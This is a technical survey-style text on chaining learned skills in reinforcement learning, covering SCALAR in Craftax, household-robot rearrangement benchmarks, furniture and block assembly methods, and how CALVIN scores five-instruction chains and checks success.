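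The bonus fades quickly for earlier actions. Each step back multiplies its weight by 0.792, so ten steps before the boundary it has less than 10% of its full weight. If the agent got into the fight long before it reached the iron, it has to learn the connection between the fight and the bonus gradually, as V₁'s estimates for low-health states fall.

The method also depends on training the next skill until its value function is useful, then continuing to train the earlier skill so it can learn from that value function. SCALAR starts most training episodes from saved states that skip the earlier skills, so those skills have fewer chances to learn from the next skill's value function.

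It is unknown how much training across skill boundaries helps, because none of the tests in SCALAR isolates its effect. The paper tests versions without trajectory analysis and without saved states, and it varies the restart probability, the training threshold and the sharing of network layers.

### The third piece of iron

Training a skill on later rewards can make it leave the agent in better condition, but it does not correct a wrong operator. SCALAR corrects operators by giving the language model records of ten successful runs when a skill first begins to succeed. The language model uses these records to revise the operator's preconditions and effects. If the operator changes, SCALAR discards the partly trained skill and starts again.

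The records have to cover the whole run. Suppose that a pickaxe takes three pieces of iron, but the operator lists only two. The planner delivers two, and most attempts fail. Occasionally a third piece happens to lie nearby, the agent picks it up, and the skill succeeds. If we compare only the first and last states, the agent began with two pieces of iron and ended with a pickaxe and no iron, which seems to confirm the operator.

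The endpoints reveal only the net change:

final amount − initial amount = amount found − amount used.

In this run, the agent's iron count falls by 2 overall. The agent might have found none and used two, or found one and used three. A record of every change shows the count going from 2 to 3 and then to 0, so the agent found one and used three.

Looking only at successful runs makes the problem worse. If a spare piece of iron lies within reach in one world out of ten, the skill may succeed about 10% of the time, always in worlds with the spare iron. Collecting more successful endpoints would add more of the same misleading evidence.

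SCALAR therefore gives the language model a count of each action the agent took and a list of the moments when the agent's inventory, achievements or condition changed. It tells the model to correct amounts that this record shows to be wrong, but to keep a tool as a requirement unless the agent clearly managed without it, because a tool may be essential even though its count never changes.

If a skill succeeds less than 2% of the time, the language model checks a failed run for a missing precondition. If the agent died from hunger, thirst or injury, the model is not allowed to add "has eaten a cow" or "has drunk water", because the planner would schedule each of these only once and the agent has to do them repeatedly. It can instead add an item that makes survival easier, such as a sword. The skill still has to learn when to eat and drink.

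For the diamond task, most of the errors were overestimates. The language model first estimated that the agent would need 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, apparently from its knowledge of Minecraft. After three corrections, the figures were 9 wood, 5 stone and 1 iron. Overestimates waste time, though they do not make the later skills impossible. With the original estimates, about half of the training steps went to the diamond skill, compared with about three quarters after correction.

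### Results and changed recipes

The researchers trained SCALAR and six agents without skills for a billion steps per run, with five random seeds per agent. The table shows how often the agents reached each of five goals. For each goal, the first row shows the best result among the six agents without skills.

| Agent | Diamond | Eat a grown plant | Enter dungeon | Unlock ladder to mines | Enter mines |
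|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary agent | 46.9% | 55.3% | 96.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| SCALAR | 88.2% | 91.7% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 9.1% |
| Without saved states | 88.2% | 90.7% | 58.9% | 11.5% | 1.3% |
| Without saved states or trajectory analysis | 67.3% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The first two goals are in Craftax-Classic and the other three in the full game.

The last row lacks both saved states and trajectory analysis, so the effect of trajectory analysis is fairly measured by comparing it with the row above. Saved states made no difference for diamonds, so the whole fall from 88.2% to 67.3% comes from losing trajectory analysis. For the mines, the fall from 9.1% to zero comes mostly from losing the saved states, and trajectory analysis accounts only for the drop from 1.3% to zero.

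Trajectory analysis had its largest effect on eating a plant. A sapling takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the agent has to stay alive in the meantime. The tutorial does not mention this, so the original operator did not allow for it.

The comparison with the ordinary agents is less even. Those agents earned rewards for every achievement, including ones unrelated to diamonds, such as sword-making, while SCALAR trained only for the chosen goal and had a language model to plan how to reach it. The results show that this combination works well on long chains, but not that it beats other hierarchical methods. The researchers tested none, saying that no versions were fast enough for a billion steps.

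To test the operators more directly, the researchers changed one of the game's recipes at a time and measured how often the agent still collected a diamond.

| Changed recipe | Ordinary PPO agent | SCALAR with the old operator | SCALAR with trajectory analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Iron pickaxe takes 2 iron instead of 1 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe takes 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
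| Crafting table takes 3 wood instead of 2 | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |
| Iron sword takes 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

When its figure for the crafting table was wrong, SCALAR did much worse than an agent with no plan. The table comes early in the chain, so every later skill depended on a step that nearly always failed. Correcting the operator restored almost all of the lost success.

With the two changes to the pickaxe, the uncorrected agent lost 27 points when one piece of wood was missing and 83 when one piece of iron was missing. The loss was probably smaller for wood because trees are common, so the skill can often fetch the extra wood itself, whereas only about 3% of stone squares contain iron. Endpoints mislead most in cases like the missing wood, because the skill succeeds often enough to make a false operator look roughly right.

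Another way to deal with uncertain supplies is to keep checking them. In *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), a program tests the preconditions at every step. If the agent is on its way to make a stone pickaxe and no longer has any stone, the program switches it back to mining. SCALAR, by contrast, carries out its skills in a fixed order.

In Craftax-Classic, the constantly checking agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 94% of episodes and collected a diamond in 16%. It had a tenth of SCALAR's training and no instruction to look for diamonds, so its diamond rate is not comparable with SCALAR's. When Bornemann and colleagues gave the same trained agent fixed lists of steps instead, its median success over the 22 achievements fell from 94.8% to 38.9%. Part of that fall came from mistakes the language model made in writing the longer lists, so the test does not measure the benefit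 of repeated checking alone.

Repeated checks detect a shortage only if someone has listed it as a condition. Bornemann and colleagues stopped the agent's health from falling below a minimum in their experiments on the full game, so that early deaths would not obscure the other results. Those experiments therefore cannot show whether the system copes with skills that leave the agent nearly dead.

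### How reliable a skill must be before the next one

SCALAR moves on to the next skill once the current one succeeds 30% of the time, according to its account of the experiments, though its list of settings gives 80%. The skill for the final goal has a target of 99%, so in practice it trains until the training budget runs out. Piriyakulkij and colleagues required a success rate above 50% for AgentOWL.

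The 30% threshold is a poor predictor of the finished agent's performance. Eight of the twelve operators that the language model first proposed for the diamond task passed SCALAR's filters. If a plan used eight skills once each, and each succeeded independently 30% of the time, the plan would succeed about once in 15,000 attempts (0.3⁸). To reach the observed 88.2%, the eight skills would have to succeed about 98% of the time on average. The skills must have become much more reliable after passing the threshold, or later skills must have made up for some of their failures.

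The researchers tried thresholds from 10% to 50%. The choice made little difference to the final result for collecting diamonds, entering the dungeon and entering the mines. A low threshold gave the agent more time to practise the last skill, which outweighed the benefit of improving the earlier ones further.

By contrast, the agent killed eight orcs in the dungeon about 30% of the time with a threshold of 50%, compared with 15 to 20% with a threshold of 10%. The researchers think that better-trained earlier skills brought the agent to the fight in a better position and with more health. This fits the idea that skills that pass the same check can still leave the agent in better or worse condition. However, the researchers did not report the agent's health on arrival, and the higher thresholds also led to more completed skills early in training, which may explain some of the improvement.

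This explanation makes the result for the mines puzzling, because the agent must kill the eight orcs before it can enter. Finding the entrance afterwards may be so hard that an advantage in the fight barely affects the result.

Agents can also be too cautious. A version of SCALAR with a transformer, a network that remembers past observations, killed eight orcs about 25% of the time, while the main version did so about 35% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to the transformer agent reacting more strongly to losing health and avoiding fights that it needed to win. A general rule that skills should preserve health would make this problem worse. How much health an agent should give up during a skill depends on what the rest of the plan requires.

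### Practising too often from the same saved states

Reaching the dungeon takes about 500 steps, so an agent that always starts from the beginning gets little practice at fighting orcs. SCALAR saves the complete game state at the boundaries between skills and starts 90% of training episodes from one of these saved states. Each saved state keeps the agent's health and surroundings exactly as the earlier skills left them, so in that respect it is better for practice than a clean starting state prepared by hand.

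In tests of different restart probabilities, the agent almost never killed eight orcs or entered the mines without such restarts. When at least 90% of episodes began at saved states, it killed the orcs in 30 to 40% of evaluation episodes and entered the mines in 8 to 10%. Restarts made little difference to diamond collection, where the earlier skills finish quickly.

Too many restarts did harm. At a restart rate of 99.9%, success was 12 to 18 percentage points higher in training than in evaluation on all four tasks. At lower rates, the gap stayed below 2 points. SCALAR trains in 1,024 copies of the game at once. If all of them restarted together, a 99.9% rate would give only about one fresh world, while a 90% rate would give about 100. The gap probably arose because the agent learned the layouts of a few saved worlds, although the researchers say they cannot rule out other causes.

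The gap is the difference between the isolated success rate and the chain success rate. A skill trained in one saved cave may learn that the orcs are to the left, but the planner will call it in caves where they are elsewhere.

Matthews and colleagues saw a similar difference in 2024 with a method that edits worlds and trains on them repeatedly. The agent collected diamonds more than 30% of the time in the most freely edited worlds, but only 7% of the time in newly generated ones. Part of that gap may exist because the editing placed resources closer to the player and made the worlds easier.

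### Useful skills that the goal does not require

SCALAR entered the dungeon in 58.4% of episodes, its weakest result. All six ordinary agents entered it more often, in 77.4% to 96.5% of episodes.

The type of network explains part of the difference. SCALAR's main version has no memory and tends to wander back and forth in narrow corridors. But an ordinary PPO agent with the same kind of network entered the dungeon 86.6% of the time, 28 points more than SCALAR. When both agents used transformers, PPO entered 96.5% of the time and SCALAR 85.2%, a gap of 11 points.

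The researchers attribute the remaining difference to fighting. The ordinary agents earn points for defeating zombies and skeletons, and this practice helps them survive later. SCALAR does not train for those fights, because an agent can enter the dungeon without winning any.

Trajectory analysis is poorly suited to finding such an omission because it identifies what successful runs needed, and some successful runs avoid every monster. Being able to fight makes success more likely but isn't strictly necessary. An operator's preconditions list requirements, so they leave out anything that only improves the odds unless the designers decide to require it.

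An agent can recover this incidental learning by also learning about goals it is not pursuing. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) defined 512 goals in Craftax and used every step of experience to update the agent's estimates for all of them. An agent that sets out for a ladder and happens to pick up coal then learns something about collecting coal.

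On the full game, this agent reached more of its goals than agents that learned only about the goal they were pursuing. However, it often did worse on easy goals, because a single network had to produce estimates for all 512 goals at once. Adding a second network focused on the current goal removed most of that disadvantage. The researchers did not combine the method with a planner, so we don't know whether it would close SCALAR's gap at the dungeon entrance.

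## Household rearrangement and furniture assembly: skills that end where the next cannot start

In Craftax, an agent could reach a skill's goal with too little health left for the next skill. Similarly, a household robot can finish a skill with its base parked too far from a drawer, a can pushed behind a box, or a chair leg lying at an odd angle. Robotics researchers call this the hand-off problem. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups measured how much it lowered success rates in simulated apartments and furniture assembly, and tried to eliminate the losses through training. Their success rates are now dated, but Zhang and colleagues' 2026 results show that the problem persists.

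### The Home Assistant Benchmark

*Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator of furnished apartments and a set of three chores called the Home Assistant Benchmark. The robot is a Fetch, which has a wheeled base, a seven-jointed arm and a gripper.

| Task | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Tidy House | Move five objects to assigned places on open surfaces |
| Prepare Groceries | Take two items out of an open fridge and put another one in |
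| Set Table | Take a bowl from a closed drawer and a fruit from a closed fridge, put the fruit in the bowl on the table, and close the drawer and fridge |

Szot and colleagues trained separate skills for navigating, picking, placing, and opening and closing the fridge or a drawer. The robot receives each object's start and goal positions, but not its name. A planner with perfect knowledge of the task calls the skills in the right order, so every task failure comes from the skills. The Tidy House task takes 20 skill calls, four per object: navigate to the object, pick it up, navigate to its destination and place it.

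Grasping is simplified. If the robot closes its gripper within 15 centimetres of an object, the nearest object snaps into the gripper and cannot slip out. Picking succeeds when the arm returns to its resting position with the target in the gripper. Taking the wrong object ends the attempt in failure. The attempt also fails if the contact forces on the robot add up to more than 5,000 newtons.

Tested on its own, the picking skill succeeded 91.7% of the time with familiar objects and furniture, 86.3% in new apartment layouts, and 52.7% when the object lay on unfamiliar furniture, such as an armchair or a shelf, where the arm has less room. Even a robot without cameras succeeded 78% of the time, since it knew the target's coordinates and could feel its way there, but it took the wrong object three times as often as a robot with cameras.

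In all these attempts, the robot started within reach of the object, whereas in a full task the navigation skill has to get it there first.

### How success fell along the chain

*Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (Gu, Chaplot and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original chained skills almost never completed a full task. Gu and colleagues rebuilt the system with corrected furniture models, better rewards and a slightly easier version of the Set Table chore, in which the fruit goes on the table instead of in the bowl. The improved chain completed 57.4% of tasks in familiar layouts, averaged over the three chores, and 31.1% in a layout the robot had not seen in training.

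A single policy trained to do everything completed 1.8% in both cases. It never learned to let go of an object, probably because letting go comes last in a long sequence whose earlier steps all require holding on. It reached 1.8% only because the researchers forced the gripper open at the end of each run. During training, the single policy received the reward for whichever step it was on, so the chain's advantage did not come simply from rewards for the separate steps.

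A stage counts as a success only if the robot has completed every earlier one, so success rates fall from stage to stage. *VER* (2022) used the same benchmark with a gripper that has to touch an object before holding it. Its picking skill succeeded 90% of the time in training, but a chain of such skills completed Tidy House 2% of the time. The task has ten picking or placing steps, so the average step, including the drive to it, succeeded about 68% of the time once the earlier steps had succeeded (0.68¹⁰ ≈ 0.02). Success dropped most after placing, because the navigation skill made more errors on the way to the next object.

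The scoring can attribute a failure to the wrong skill. Gu and colleagues count an object as placed once the robot has released it within 15 centimetres of its goal. If the object then rolls off the table, the next picking stage fails, because it also requires the earlier objects to be in place. Some of the placing skill's mistakes therefore lower the picking skill's conditional success rate.

The robot uses a cruder test than the scorers do to decide when to start the next skill. It ends the picking skill when it holds something and its hand is near the resting position. It ends the drawer-opening skill when its hand has moved at least 30 centimetres away from the resting position and come back. Neither test checks the object or the drawer, so a robot that has opened the wrong drawer will continue with its plan.

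Hand-off failures in this benchmark have two causes. The next skill may start from a state it was never trained on, or from one where the task is impossible because the object is out of reach. More training can help with the first cause, but not with the second unless the skill itself changes.

### Letting skills start from more places

Gu and colleagues describe the choice of starting states as a trade-off. A skill has high achievability if it succeeds from most of the states it is supposed to start from. Two skills are composable if the second can succeed from every state in which the first might end. This is essentially the condition Konidaris and colleagues gave for a safe hand-off. Adding starting states can make a skill more composable, but it also makes the skill harder to learn.

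The original picking skill keeps the robot's base still and starts from the free spot on the floor closest to the object, with a little random variation. When Gu and colleagues trained it from anywhere within 2 metres of the object, its success in Tidy House fell from 95% to 45%. Many of the new starting positions made the object impossible to pick up without moving the base.

They therefore let the base move while the arm worked, so the robot could drive closer before reaching. This also made navigation easier, since the robot could aim for any suitable spot near the object rather than a single chosen point. They penalised the navigation skill for collisions.

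| System | Familiar layouts | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Fixed-base skills | 57.4% | 31.1% |
| Fixed-base skills trained from wider starts | 37.7% | 18.1% |
| Fixed-base skills with collision penalty | 65.2% | 44.6% |
| Moving-base skills | 64.9% | 36.2% |
| Moving-base skills with collision penalty | 67.9% | 49.2% |
| Moving-base skills with collision penalty and a choice of parking spots | 71.2% | 55.0% |

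The full method beat the fixed-base chain by 23.9 percentage points in the new layout. More than half of that gain, 13.5 points, came from penalizing collisions during navigation, which prevents side effects such as knocking the fridge shut just before the robot needs to put something in it. Letting the base move then added 4.6 points, and the choice of parking spots added 5.8.

A moving base can also keep a skill from acting on the wrong object. In one example, the navigation skill stopped between two drawers. The fixed-base skill opened the wrong drawer, while the moving-base skill opened the one that held the bowl.

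Even moving-base skills got worse when the range of starts became too wide. In familiar layouts, the full method completed 69.5% of tasks with starts up to 1.5 metres from the target, 71.2% with starts up to 2 metres, 67.4% with starts up to 2.5 metres and 55.2% with starts up to 4 metres. The skills could correct the agent's position when it stopped in a bad spot, but they could not replace navigation across a room.

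*VER* offers a cleaner test of the moving base. Its picking skill succeeded 90% of the time in training whether or not it could move the base, but a moving base raised success on the full Tidy House task from 2% to 32%. A chain of ten steps that each succeeded 90% of the time would succeed 35% of the time. So if placing is about as reliable as picking, the hand-offs in the improved chain lowered its success rate very little.

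The picking and placing skills had learned to drive the robot around, although their training tasks didn't require it. When the researchers removed the navigation skill, the robot still picked up the first object in half the runs and put it where it belonged in a fifth of them. The researchers think the skills learned this early in training, when the robot occasionally drifted a short way from the object and sometimes came back.

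Szot and colleagues had locked the base to speed up training, and *VER* confirms that it does. No one could have predicted from the isolated success rate how much a locked base would lower success in a chain. Letting the base move helped much less in the other two chores, raising success from 0% to 5% in Prepare Groceries and from 0% to 7.5% on the first object in Set Table. Both chores require the robot to work inside a fridge or drawer.

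### Why widening gets harder as chains grow

A robot assembling furniture can disturb many loose parts. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble an IKEA table and an IKEA chair. Each takes four skills, one for each part the arm attaches. At first, the arm practised each skill separately, with the parts within 2 centimetres and 3 degrees of their usual placements.

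An earlier method, policy sequencing, trains each skill further on the states in which the previous one ended. This widens the range of states from which the skill works. But a skill that starts from more varied states usually ends in more varied states too, so each later skill in the chain has to work from an even wider range.

Suppose a loose part starts within 2 centimetres of its intended position and each skill can push it up to 2 centimetres further. After three skills, it may be anywhere within 8 centimetres, an area 16 times as large. With two loose parts, the fourth skill has to handle 16², or 256, times as many combinations of positions. The agent also has the fewest chances to practise this skill in the full chain, because every earlier skill must succeed first.

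With policy sequencing, the robot learned to attach the first three parts of the chair but not the fourth. As the third skill trained on a wider range of starting states, its ending states also became more varied. The arm returned to its starting pose after each part, so most of this variation must have come from the furniture.

### Rewarding a skill for where it ends

Lee and colleagues' method, T-STAR, also trains each skill on the previous one's end states, but it rewards the earlier skill for ending in states that suit the next one. It checks this with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two groups of states apart.

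Take two consecutive skills, 1 and 2. The discriminator D₂ should output 1 for states from which skill 2 has succeeded and 0 for states in which skill 1 has ended. Training minimises

L₂ = average of (D₂(s) − 1)² over successful starts of skill 2 + average of D₂(s)² over end states of skill 1.

The reward for skill 1 is then

R₁ = λ₁ × task reward + λ₂ × imitation reward + λ₃ × D₂(s′).

The agent earns the task reward for attaching the part and the imitation reward for matching the movements in 200 recorded demonstrations. The last term applies only when skill 1 has succeeded, and s′ is the state in which that skill ended. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each term counts. The method retrains the discriminators on new examples as the skills change.

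A little algebra shows what the discriminator measures. If state s has density p(s) among the successful starts and q(s) among the end states, the output that minimises the loss is

D₂(s) = p(s) / (p(s) + q(s)).

D₂ is 0.75 for a state three times as common among successful starts as among end states, and 0.5 for a state equally common in both. It measures how typical a state is of successful starts, rather than how likely skill 2 is to succeed from it. If skill 1 ends in some state very often, D₂ can be low there even when skill 2 always succeeds from it.

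The table below compares the two methods after equal amounts of training. Progress is the average share of the four parts that the robot attached.

| Method | Table: progress | Table: complete | Chair: progress | Chair: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sequencing | 0.63 | 59% | 0.77 | 0% |
| T-STAR | 0.90 | 87% | 0.89 | 56% |

The best single policy made progress of only 0.21 on the table and 0.22 on the chair, which is less than one part.

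The chair results include an average progress score of 0.77 but no finished chairs, which shows how misleading average progress can be. However, the two figures probably come from different sets of runs, because a robot that never attaches the fourth part can average at most 0.75. T-STAR's figures are consistent with each other. If the 44% of runs that failed had all attached exactly three parts, average progress would be 0.89, as reported. The fourth skill would then have a conditional success rate of about 56%, and the earlier skills would almost never fail.

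The table results are less clear evidence about hand-offs, so the chair results are better evidence for T-STAR. Policy sequencing averaged 0.63 on the table and completed it in 59% of runs, so the failed runs must have averaged only about 0.1, and most of them would have failed on the first leg. No skill runs before the first leg, so a hand-off cannot have caused those failures.

### Passing feasibility backwards

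T-STAR connects each skill only to the one after it, which isn't always enough. For example, a robot hand can hold a toy block firmly but at an angle that prevents it from fitting onto other blocks. *Sequential Dexterity* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a 16-joint robot hand that builds with Lego-like blocks. The hand searches a box for the right block, turns it to a good position, grasps it and inserts it into the structure.

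The researchers first train the skills in order, starting each from states in which the previous one succeeded. They then work backwards from the end. For the insertion skill, they train a feasibility function F₄, which predicts from the last ten observations of a grasp how much reward the insertion will earn:

L₄ = |F₄(last ten observations) − total reward of the insertion|.

A single observation would not be enough, because it can't show whether the block is still moving. The grasping skill then trains with the reward

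R₃′ = λ₁ × R₃ + λ₂ × F₄,

where R₃ is its original reward for lifting the block. Next, the researchers run the improved grasping skill to learn F₃, use F₃ to improve the turning skill, and continue back to the search. This lets the needs of the insertion influence how the hand turns the block two steps earlier.

The resulting grasping skill favoured blocks with their studs facing up, which suits the insertion. T-STAR's discriminator also accepted many blocks with their studs facing sideways. The hand can lift such a block, so the grasp passes its check, but the block is then hard to insert.

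| Method | Blocks | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy trained from scratch | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Policy sequencing | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| T-STAR | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Backward feasibility, current observation only | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Backward feasibility, last ten observations | 0.46 | 0.60 |

In the tool task, the hand picks up a hammer, spatula or spoon and turns it to a usable position. This takes only two skills, so there are no distant steps to pass information to, yet the method still beat T-STAR by 23 percentage points. Part of its advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps from predicting the next skill's reward directly rather than judging how familiar a state looks.

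The hand can also use the feasibility functions during a task to go back to an earlier skill or skip one. Chen and colleagues report that allowing up to three such switches improved success by more than 30%, so the figures in the table may not come from better training alone.

On a real robot, the method placed a single block in 12 of 20 attempts for one shape and 10 of 20 for another, compared with 3 of 15 and 5 of 18 for T-STAR. It stacked two blocks in 5 of 15 attempts, while T-STAR failed in all 13 of its attempts. These samples are small, and the robot needed a hand-programmed push to finish each insertion.

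Both T-STAR and backward feasibility fit each skill to the ones that follow it in a fixed order. A grasp trained for insertion may be poor for handing the block to a person. Gu and colleagues' moving-base skills can work in more than one order, but their method does little to stop a skill from leaving objects in bad positions.

### Recording what happened during an attempt

Shukla, Tao and Su (2024), in *ManiSkill-HAB*, rebuilt the Home Assistant Benchmark with realistic grasping. The robot has to close its fingers around an object, and the object can slip. The benchmark also records what happened in each attempt as a list of events. There are five possible events for picking:

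| Event | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Contact | The gripper touches the target |
| Grasp | The gripper takes hold of the target |
| Drop | The gripper loses the target |
| Success | The arm is back at rest with the target in the gripper, and the robot is still |
| Excessive force | The robot's collision forces since the start add up to more than 5,000 newtons |

The benchmark lists the events in each attempt in order and gives the attempt exactly one label. "Contact, grasp, success" is a straightforward success. If the robot drops the object on the way but recovers, the attempt is a winding success. Contact with no grasp means the robot could not grasp the object, and an empty list means it never reached the object. Separate labels cover attempts that succeed and then go wrong.

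Shukla and colleagues ran each skill 1,000 times per object, for up to 200 time steps per run. The following results are for three objects in Tidy House, each with its own picking skill.

| Outcome | Soup can | Potted meat can | Cracker box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward success | 75.1% | 48.6% | 60.9% |
| Dropped the object but recovered | 3.2% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Succeeded, then dropped the object | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
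| Succeeded, then used excessive force | 2.8% | 28.8% | 8.7% |
| **Succeeded at some moment** | **81.1%** | **81.7%** | **71.6%** |
| Failed through excessive force | 15.7% | 12.4% | 17.3% |
| Never reached the object | 2.6% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Could not grasp the object | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Other failures | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The robot had nearly the same success rate with the soup can as with the potted meat can, but it went on to use excessive force in 28.8% of the attempts with the potted meat and only 2.8% of those with the soup.

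The labels can also help explain a low success rate. The gripper can hold a cracker box only across its narrowest side. A skill trained on all nine objects picked up the box 29.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for a skill trained only on the box. The shared skill touched the box but could not grasp it in 28.2% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for the specialised skill. The shared skill also failed through excessive force twice as often.

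For placing, the labels show how the object reached its goal. In Tidy House, the robot succeeded in 65.8% of attempts. It released the object at its goal in 26.8% of all attempts and dropped it from further away in another 25.3%. Sugar boxes were the extreme case, with 6.3% released at the goal and 34.9% dropped. Both count as success because nothing breaks in this simulator, but dropping a glass in a real kitchen would be a failure.

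Shukla and colleagues used the labels to choose demonstrations for training robots by imitation. In Prepare Groceries, robots that saw only gentle placements placed objects gently about three times as often as they dropped them. Robots that saw only drops dropped objects about twice as often as they placed them gently. Their success rates were similar, at 45.7% and 49.2%, so the success rate barely reflected the difference in behavior.

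A label records what happened in a failed attempt but doesn't identify the cause. In the new layout, the robot never closed the fridge, because the open door stood against a wall and the arm could not reach the handle. The benchmark labelled 81.2% of these attempts as excessive force and 18.9% as failures to reach the fridge. An engineer who saw only the labels might train the robot to push more gently, but the arm would still be unable to reach the handle.

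### Success at some moment and success at the end

Shukla and colleagues report two success rates. "Success once" counts an attempt as successful if the robot meets all the conditions at any time during the 200 steps. "Success at end" requires the conditions to hold at the last step. The two rates can differ widely for fridges, where the force limit is 10,000 newtons.

| Skill | Layout | Success once | Success at end |
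|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | New | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Open fridge | Familiar | 83.4% | 82.2% |
| Open fridge | New | 88.1% | 37.3% |
| Close fridge | Familiar | 86.8% | 25.0% |

The fridge-opening skill has a slightly higher success-once rate in the new layout than in familiar ones, but its success-at-end rate is less than half what it is in familiar layouts. The two measures differ only because of attempts in which the robot opened the fridge, met every condition and then exceeded the force limit.

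The relevant success rate depends on when the planner starts the next skill. In Shukla and colleagues' chains, the simulator detects success at once and the next skill begins before the later collisions can happen. A real robot has to detect success from its own sensors. If it reacts late, or runs each skill for a fixed time, its success rate could be closer to 37% than to 88%.

### What still held the chains back

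Shukla and colleagues also estimated how often each chain would succeed if hand-offs between skills caused no failures, by multiplying the success rates of the skills when tested separately. In Tidy House, picking worked 81.8% of the time and placing 65.8%, so the robot should deliver one object about 54% of the time and all five about 4.5% of the time (0.538⁵ ≈ 0.045). The researchers call this product an optimistic upper bound, though a real chain can sometimes exceed it.

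When the skills were actually chained in Tidy House and Set Table, they succeeded somewhat less often than estimated. Shukla and colleagues suspect problems in the hand-offs between skills, or that the robot disturbed objects it had already placed. The robot's position can't explain the shortfall, because they replaced navigation with a teleport that puts the robot in the kind of starting position it trained from.

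They also tried an easier version that had no force limits and let an object go anywhere on the correct surface. Success rose but did not exceed 20% on any full task. They conclude that the largest difficulty is still controlling the arm and base well enough for each skill.

The clearest example of one skill interfering with a later one was in Prepare Groceries. Success dropped sharply when the robot reached into the fridge for the second item, which suggests that taking out the first had disturbed the other items on the shelf. The picking check tests only whether the robot holds the right item, so it cannot detect this disturbance.

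## CALVIN: scoring five instructions in a row

The household robots in the previous section mostly had a separate network for each skill. Many newer robots have one network that receives camera images and a written instruction, so "open the drawer" and "lift the red block" are two skills of the same network. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulated benchmark that gives such a network five instructions in a row.

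The robot is a seven-jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper. It works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch for a light bulb, a button for a green light and three coloured blocks. The benchmark defines 34 tasks. People recorded about 24 hours of training data by moving the arm freely with a virtual-reality controller, and only 1% of the data has written instructions.

The desk comes in four versions, A to D, which differ in texture and in where the door, drawer, button and switch are. In the ABC→D setting, a policy is trained on desks A, B and C and tested on D. ABCD→D and D→D are easier because the training data include the test desk.

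The main test has 1,000 chains of five instructions. In one chain, the robot must open the drawer, push a block into it, take the block back out, stack it and close the drawer. The arm starts each chain in a neutral position, but nothing resets between instructions. The evaluation program acts as a very simple planner, issuing the next instruction only after the current one has succeeded and ending the chain at the first failure. The protocol in *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) allows 360 steps per instruction, or 12 seconds at the benchmark's 30 commands a second. A robot that misses a block can try again within that time.

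### The average completed length

A policy's score is the average number of instructions it completes before the first failure. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, give the formula. If C₁ is the share of chains in which the robot completes at least one instruction, C₂ the share in which it completes at least two, and so on, then

average length = C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅.

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time at every step, independently. Its score is

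0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ = 0.900 + 0.810 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 ≈ 3.69.

Very different policies can have the same score:

| Hypothetical policy | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | C₄ | C₅ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time at each step | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.9% | 65.6% | 59.0% | 3.69 |
| Completes the whole chain or nothing | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 3.69 |
| Never completes a fifth instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68.6% | 0% | 3.69 |
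| Always fails one kind of task and never fails another | 91.2% | 82.5% | 73.7% | 65.0% | 56.2% | 3.69 |

The chain success rate, C₅, ranges from 0% to 74% in these examples. In general, if the average is L, C₅ is at most L/5 and at least L − 4 (or zero, if L is below 4).

Publishing all five shares helps, but it doesn't always reveal why a policy fails. The last row assumes that 43.8% of chains contain the impossible task, once each and equally often in every position. Its shares are within three percentage points of those of the policy that fails by chance, yet a planner should treat the two policies differently. Retrying would help with chance failures, while the other policy always succeeds as long as the planner avoids the impossible task.

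Success rates for each task would tell these two policies apart. Ma and colleagues also calculate these rates, dividing each task's successes by the number of times the robot attempted it. They use them only for diagnosis, because a failure ends the chain, which leaves some tasks with far fewer attempts than others. For example, the robot must already be holding a block to place it, so it attempts that task only in chains that have gone well so far.

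### What the success check compares

The evaluation program saves the simulator's state when an instruction begins. After every step, it compares the current state with the saved one, using a rule for the task in question:

| Task | What must have changed since the instruction began |
|---|---|
| Push a block | The block has moved more than 10 cm in the right direction and is on a surface at both moments |
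| Rotate a block | It has turned more than 60° about the vertical axis and tilted less than 30° |
| Open or close the drawer | The drawer has moved at least 10 cm |
| Move the sliding door | The door has moved at least 12 cm |
| Switch a light | The light has gone from off to on, or from on to off |
| Place a block | The robot has let go of the block it was holding, and the block touches the intended part of the desk |

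The full rule for lifting the red block from the table has three conditions. Let z₀ be the block's height when the instruction began and z its height now. The check passes if

- z − z₀ is more than 5 cm,
- the block was touching the table when the instruction began, and
- the block is now touching the robot and nothing else.

Mees and colleagues also say in their paper that the gripper must not be touching the block at the start, but the published code has that condition switched off. A robot whose fingers are already around the block when the instruction arrives can therefore pass. In their code's changelog, Mees, Hermann and colleagues also record a change to the rules for pushing and lifting, so the earliest scores may not be exactly comparable with later ones.

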